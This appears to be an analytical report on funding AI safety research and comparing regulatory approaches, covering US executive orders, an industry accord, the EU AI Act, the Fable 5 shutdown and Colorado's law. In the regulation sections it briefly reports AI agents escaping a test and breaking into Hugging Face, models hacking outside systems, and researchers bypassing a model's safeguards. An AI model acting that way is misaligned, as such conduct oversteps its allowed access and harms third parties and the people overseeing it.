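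Safer systems also attract more users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. If research halved the rate of harm per task but the number of tasks tripled, total harm would rise by 50%. This could still be a good outcome if the benefits roughly tripled too, but it would be a bad one if the extra uses brought little benefit or a small chance of disaster.

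A good test result can also create false confidence. Chen and colleagues warn that progress on their ten faults does not show that a model is safe overall. A company might still use such results to justify giving a model access to bank accounts or medical records, where it might fail in ways that nobody tested.

Funders can reduce some of these dangers through the terms of a grant. They can ask applicants how a developer or a criminal might use the results, and pay for outside review before publication. If the results would help attackers, funders can require researchers to share them with defenders first. But other researchers can't check or build on work that is kept secret.

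### One best bet or several

If a funder knew the return on every project, and those returns never fell as it spent more, it should give all its money to the best one. A small donor may be close to this case, because a modest gift hardly changes the returns in a field and other donors can cover the rest. When a funder supplies a large share of the money in AI safety, returns fall as the best projects get the money they can use, so it should start funding another field once the next dollar would do more good there.

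Uncertainty is another reason to spread money, especially when several approaches could solve the same problem. Suppose five methods for detecting deceptive models each have a 20% chance of working, and one success is enough. If the methods succeed or fail independently, funding all five instead of one raises the chance of a solution from 20% to 67%.

Funders can easily overestimate how independent the methods are. If all five rely on a model's written reasoning being honest, they could all fail for the same reason, and the chance of a solution might be little better than 20%. A portfolio should therefore contain methods with different assumptions, which matters more than the number of grants. Splitting the money also fails if each project needs a minimum sum. Fifty grants of $200,000 would pay for many small studies, but no single grant would be large enough to build a secure data centre.

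Disagreement among experts can be a reason to pay for a small trial. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the ratings varied most for research on AI systems designed so that their safety can be proven. The 12 raters gave this area an average importance of 3.92, but they were so divided that few of them held a view close to the average. The area ranked 45th, so a funder who looked only at the ranking would pass over it.

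Suppose a $10 million project of this kind has a 15% chance of preventing $50 million of harm and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is $7.5 million, less than its cost. But if a $1 million pilot could show whether the project would work, the funder would pay the $10 million only after a good result. The expected gain would then be 15% of the $40 million net benefit, minus $1 million for the pilot, or $5 million, so the pilot is worth funding even though the project would not be without it.

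## Choosing which uses, models and companies to regulate

Funders pay people to find safer methods, and regulators can require companies to use them. A rule can apply to a use of AI, such as sorting job applications, to a model, such as one that can hack into a bank, or to a company, such as a large developer. The choice affects which harms the rule prevents and which benefits it puts at risk.

### One harm, three kinds of rule

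Since September 2026 the US government has had three policies, one of each kind, on AI-assisted break-ins to computer systems. Two come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The third is a voluntary accord with six companies.

The order addresses uses by telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. This priority applies whichever model the criminal used, and it does not affect researchers who test a system with its owner's permission. But prosecutors act only after the damage is done, and they often can't reach attackers abroad.

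The order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can therefore find a dangerous model before any criminal has it, but only if the developer takes part.

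In a safety accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The layers are internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

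The Hugging Face break-in falls mainly under the accord. Computer crime laws generally require intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. A review just before release would have come too late, because the agents escaped during a test. The accord's internal controls could have prevented the break-in, because they apply during training and testing. But they would not stop a criminal gang from using a model downloaded from a developer that never signed the accord.

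| Where the rule applies | What it catches | What it misses | What happens to benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Break-ins with any model | Attackers abroad, accidents, anything before the damage | Lawful uses continue |
| Model | Dangerous abilities before release | Models that nobody submits, escapes during testing | Defenders lose access along with attackers |
| Company | Poor controls at any stage of development | Developers outside the scheme, most criminal misuse | Products stay on sale, but checks cost money and time |

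Suppose lawful users gain $800 million a year from a model, while criminals use it to do $300 million of damage. If prosecutions deter a tenth of the crime, they prevent $30 million of harm and lawful users lose almost nothing. Withdrawing the model would prevent up to $300 million of harm, but lawful users would lose $800 million. If the criminals could do two-thirds of the damage with other models, withdrawal would prevent only $100 million. Withdrawal is easier to justify when a single attack could do more damage than any punishment could compensate for.

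### Europe's list of uses

The EU AI Act mostly regulates uses, which it sorts into tiers. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates that now apply.

| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Don't do it | 2 February 2025 |
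| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit checks, life and health insurance pricing, policing | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to this tier | |

The European Commission proposed the original list of high-risk uses in 2021, and the European Parliament and member states amended it before adopting the AI Act in 2024. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area on the list and is at least as risky as the uses listed. It must consider how much harm the use has already caused, how severe future harm could be, whether people can avoid or reverse the outcome, and how large and likely the benefits are.

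Recorded harms and benefits therefore both count, but the Act gives them no weights and sets no rate of harm that would put a use on the list. The list reflects a judgement that a wrong decision about a job or a loan matters more than a bad film recommendation. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether hiring software discriminates more than the recruiters it replaces.

The tiers fit some of the regulator's four problems better than others. Cancer-screening software is a medical device, so it counts as high-risk, though the duties don't start until August 2028. A general-purpose chatbot that talks to a suicidal user normally falls in the transparency tier, where the company's main duty is to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. Separate vehicle laws cover most of driverless-car safety. A criminal's cyberattack isn't on the list, because the high-risk duties apply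 to people who supply or use AI systems openly.

### When an agency can waive the safeguards

The US government has a similar category for its own use of AI, which an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, calls "high-impact." A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as a diagnosis or a decision about benefits. The memo gave agencies a year to meet minimum safeguards or stop using the system. The safeguards require agencies to test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight, and let people appeal.

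An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work.

A waiver on the first ground can save lives. Suppose a public hospital has software that would prevent 20 deaths a year, and six months of testing would uncover faults that would otherwise kill three patients. Waiting six months to save those three would mean ten deaths the software could have prevented, so the waiver is the better choice. If the software would prevent only four deaths a year, waiting would mean only two such deaths, and the hospital should test first.

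The second ground is looser because it lets an agency put its own operations ahead of a safeguard without showing that this makes the public safer. Under either ground, the officer must write a risk assessment, but the agency that wants the system also judges how much good it will do. An outside check on the claimed benefit would make the waivers easier to trust.

### Europe's line around models

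Regulating AI by a list of uses works badly for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and look for security holes. The EU therefore added duties for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

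The EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", including safety testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, an amount the preamble treats as a rough sign of capability. The threshold is not based on a rate of harm and doesn't measure what users gain. Legislators did consider one kind of benefit. They cited the contribution of open models to research and growth, and exempted those without systemic risk from some of the paperwork.

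One advantage of computing power is that a developer can measure it before anyone is hurt. But as training methods improve, later models can reach the same abilities with less computing power. A fixed threshold will then miss some dangerous models unless the Commission updates it or designates those models individually.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

The June executive order was supposed to keep American oversight voluntary, and it states that its section on models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both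 models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The evidence of danger was that Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. Officials disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the shutdown removed little danger.

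The executive order itself recognises that defenders benefit from such models, since it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them. The Atlantic Council's account includes no estimate of what users lost during the shutdown.

If the loss was, hypothetically, $20 million a day, the 19-day shutdown cost $380 million. To justify that cost, the shutdown had to lower the chance of a $10 billion attack by at least 3.8 percentage points. An attack with a 1-in-100 chance each year has only about a 0.05% chance of happening in any 19-day period. The shutdown would therefore have been worthwhile only if officials knew of a much greater danger, or if it had lasting effects. It may have had lasting effects, because Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

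The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now decides in practice when companies may release their best models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the arrangement as preapproval.

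Companies can still legally decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as a possible gap in the scheme, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product with 90 minutes' notice has a strong reason to take part. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of the scheme for the leading American developers, but not for a foreign company that publishes its model for anyone to download.

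CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence of danger leads to a restriction, or whether officials consider the benefits.

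Several critics accept the idea of a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls it reasonable in principle but wants published thresholds and time limits. She points out that encryption export rules used public thresholds, such as key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

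The legal basis is also shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export rules a strained fit for the order against Anthropic. A Biden-era rule would have created an export control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

### Rules for companies

California's governor asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's AI safety bill. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and independent evaluators and whistleblowers would be able to show where the companies are wrong.

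The California report counts observed harms as evidence, along with modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had called for a high standard of evidence in 2024. The report says policy should balance benefits against material risks, and names medicine, farming and transport among the fields that could gain. It doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks, and it leaves out effects on jobs and the environment.

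They advise policymakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing whom it covers, and to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The law that followed, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. State officials must review the definitions every year.

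The revenue test spares start-ups, which protects some of AI's benefits, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Users lose little whether or not the law covers a company, because no company needs its permission to release a model. The thresholds rest on little evidence, but that is easier to accept here than it would be for a ban.

The White House accord has no revenue test and no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump as calling it "morally binding". The accord followed several companies' disclosures that their models had hacked outside systems, so recorded harm played a larger part in it than in the choice of the 10²⁵-calculation threshold. Trump also pointed to a benefit, the "unbelievable growth" he expects from AI.

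The signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, CNA reports. They are to set minimum standards for their controls and hold board committee meetings by 31 January 2027. The accord does not rule out making these steps law later. If the auditors publish their findings, legislators will know more about how well the checks work before deciding whether to make them compulsory.

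### Colorado replaces its law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions about people, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

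Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties to inform people and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Violations can cost a company up to $20,000 each.

One reading is that Colorado avoided a costly mistake. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that critics objected to the law's broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Legislators from both parties evidently wanted a change, since the replacement passed 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate.

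The other reading is that people lost a protection before it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the original law covered decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. A record of a biased decision may help a rejected applicant complain afterwards, but a duty of care gives the company a reason to look for bias beforehand. Older discrimination laws still apply.

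The votes are weak evidence for either reading, because legislators were also under pressure from the courts. The Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit in April, and three days later a judge froze enforcement of the original law, according to LawFuel. Colorado also learned little about costs or harms from the reversal, since no company ever had to comply with the original law. If the state had started with one kind of decision, such as hiring, it could have compared complaints and compliance costs before and after the rules took effect.

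### Europe postpones its rules

The Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk rules for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied, and denied that the EU was backing down (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Large technology firms had lobbied for looser rules, according to the same article. Industry and member states also doubted that companies and regulators were ready (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

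The delay spares companies from paying to comply twice, once before the standards exist and again when they arrive. If a firm would have spent €200,000 on its first attempt and then had to redo half of it, waiting saves €100,000. But the delay only postpones the rest of the cost. Raposo (2026) makes a similar complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

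Job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for the Act's high-risk safeguards, and some will wait longer. A system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys hiring software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without those safeguards.

The legislators were stricter where the recorded harm was clear and the benefit was hard to see. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus also gives some firms with fewer than 750 employees simpler paperwork and lower fines. A faulty system from one of these firms can do customers the same harm as one from a larger firm, so the concession trades some protection for lower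 costs.

### Scoring proposals

Legislators comparing dozens of such bills may want a score for each. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) presents software that measures how closely a policy's text relates to five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each goal has several weighted criteria, 31 in total. Under safety, for example, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

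The software cuts a policy into overlapping 200-word passages. It converts each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each passage is to each criterion. The most similar passage determines the policy's score on that criterion, so one relevant paragraph in a long bill is enough for a high score.

Carvão and colleagues developed the criteria using 24 expert interviews and 91 model policies, then checked the scores in three ways.

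- They compared each model policy's highest score with the goal they had assigned to it. The two matched for 73 of the 91, but the same policies had helped shape the criteria. The 20 safety policies scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3).
- They ran the software on 883 further American documents. It sorted them much as two commercial AI models did, except that the three often disagreed about whether a document concerned safety or national security.
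- They asked six commercial models to score policies with the same criteria. These models tended to see only the main subject. Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the software gave it 50 and 39.

These checks suggest that the software can identify what a policy is about. They don't show that a high-scoring policy would reduce harm, and Carvão and colleagues don't claim that it would. The software also can't distinguish a passage that requires something from one that grants an exemption, so a bill that requires audits could score the same on audits as a bill that abolishes them.

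Colorado's original law shows the limit. It covered the criteria for civil and human rights more broadly than any other policy in the collection, scoring above 67 on three of the five, but it never protected anyone.

The instrument is more useful for exposing value judgements. Suppose one bill scores 80 for testing and 20 for whistleblowers, a second scores 20 for testing and 80 for whistleblowers, and both score 50 on every other safety criterion. With the weights above, the first bill scores higher overall, by 54.5 to 45.5. Swapping the two weights would put the second bill ahead by the same margin.

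No experiment can show which weights are correct. The interviewees found the weights too abstract to criticise, so Carvão and colleagues set them partly from the texts and partly by judgement. Incident reporting, for instance, was a minor theme in the safety policies but got a weight of 15% because experts thought it important. One interviewee worried that long lists of criteria reward bills that intervene more. The researchers publish their code so that users can change the weights.

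The choice of goals matters as much. There is no separate score for labour, the environment or benefits to users, such as cancers found or crashes avoided. The industrial policy goal covers jobs, investment and competitiveness instead of user benefits. A regulator could use the software to find relevant passages in a large set of bills, but it would still have to estimate the harms and benefits itself.

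### An order of work for a small regulator

1. **Check which laws already apply.** Breaking into a bank is a crime with or without AI, and road safety agencies can already recall driverless cars. If a law exists but nobody enforces it, more inspectors may help sooner than a new law.
2. **Write down the evidence on both sides.** The regulator needs a rate of harm, a benefit and a break-even point for each problem, with a range wherever a figure is missing.
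3. **Find the few organisations that can prevent the harm.** Ten inspectors who each complete 20 inspections a year could visit 2,000 clinics once a decade. If the clinics all bought their screening software from ten suppliers, the inspectors could check every supplier twice a year and still make 180 visits to clinics.
4. **Ask companies for records first.** Collecting test results and incident records takes no product away from users. For chatbots, the regulator could begin with the few companies that have the most users, then check the services popular with teenagers.
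5. **Regulate the use where the setting determines the benefit.** Screening software may help in one hospital and miss cancers in another with different patients. A rule about when a clinic may rely on it preserves more of the benefit than a ban on the software. Limits on driverless cars near schools work in the same way.
6. **Restrict a model only for severe harms that narrower rules can't prevent.** The regulator should publish the criteria in advance, compare the model with others that attackers could use, and put an end date on any emergency order. For a downloadable model, it has to decide before release.
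7. **Start measuring before the rule begins.** The regulator should make sure that the standards exist, record the harm and the benefit for some months beforehand, and set a date for comparing them with the results. If it later weakens or withdraws the rule, it will then know what people gained and lost.
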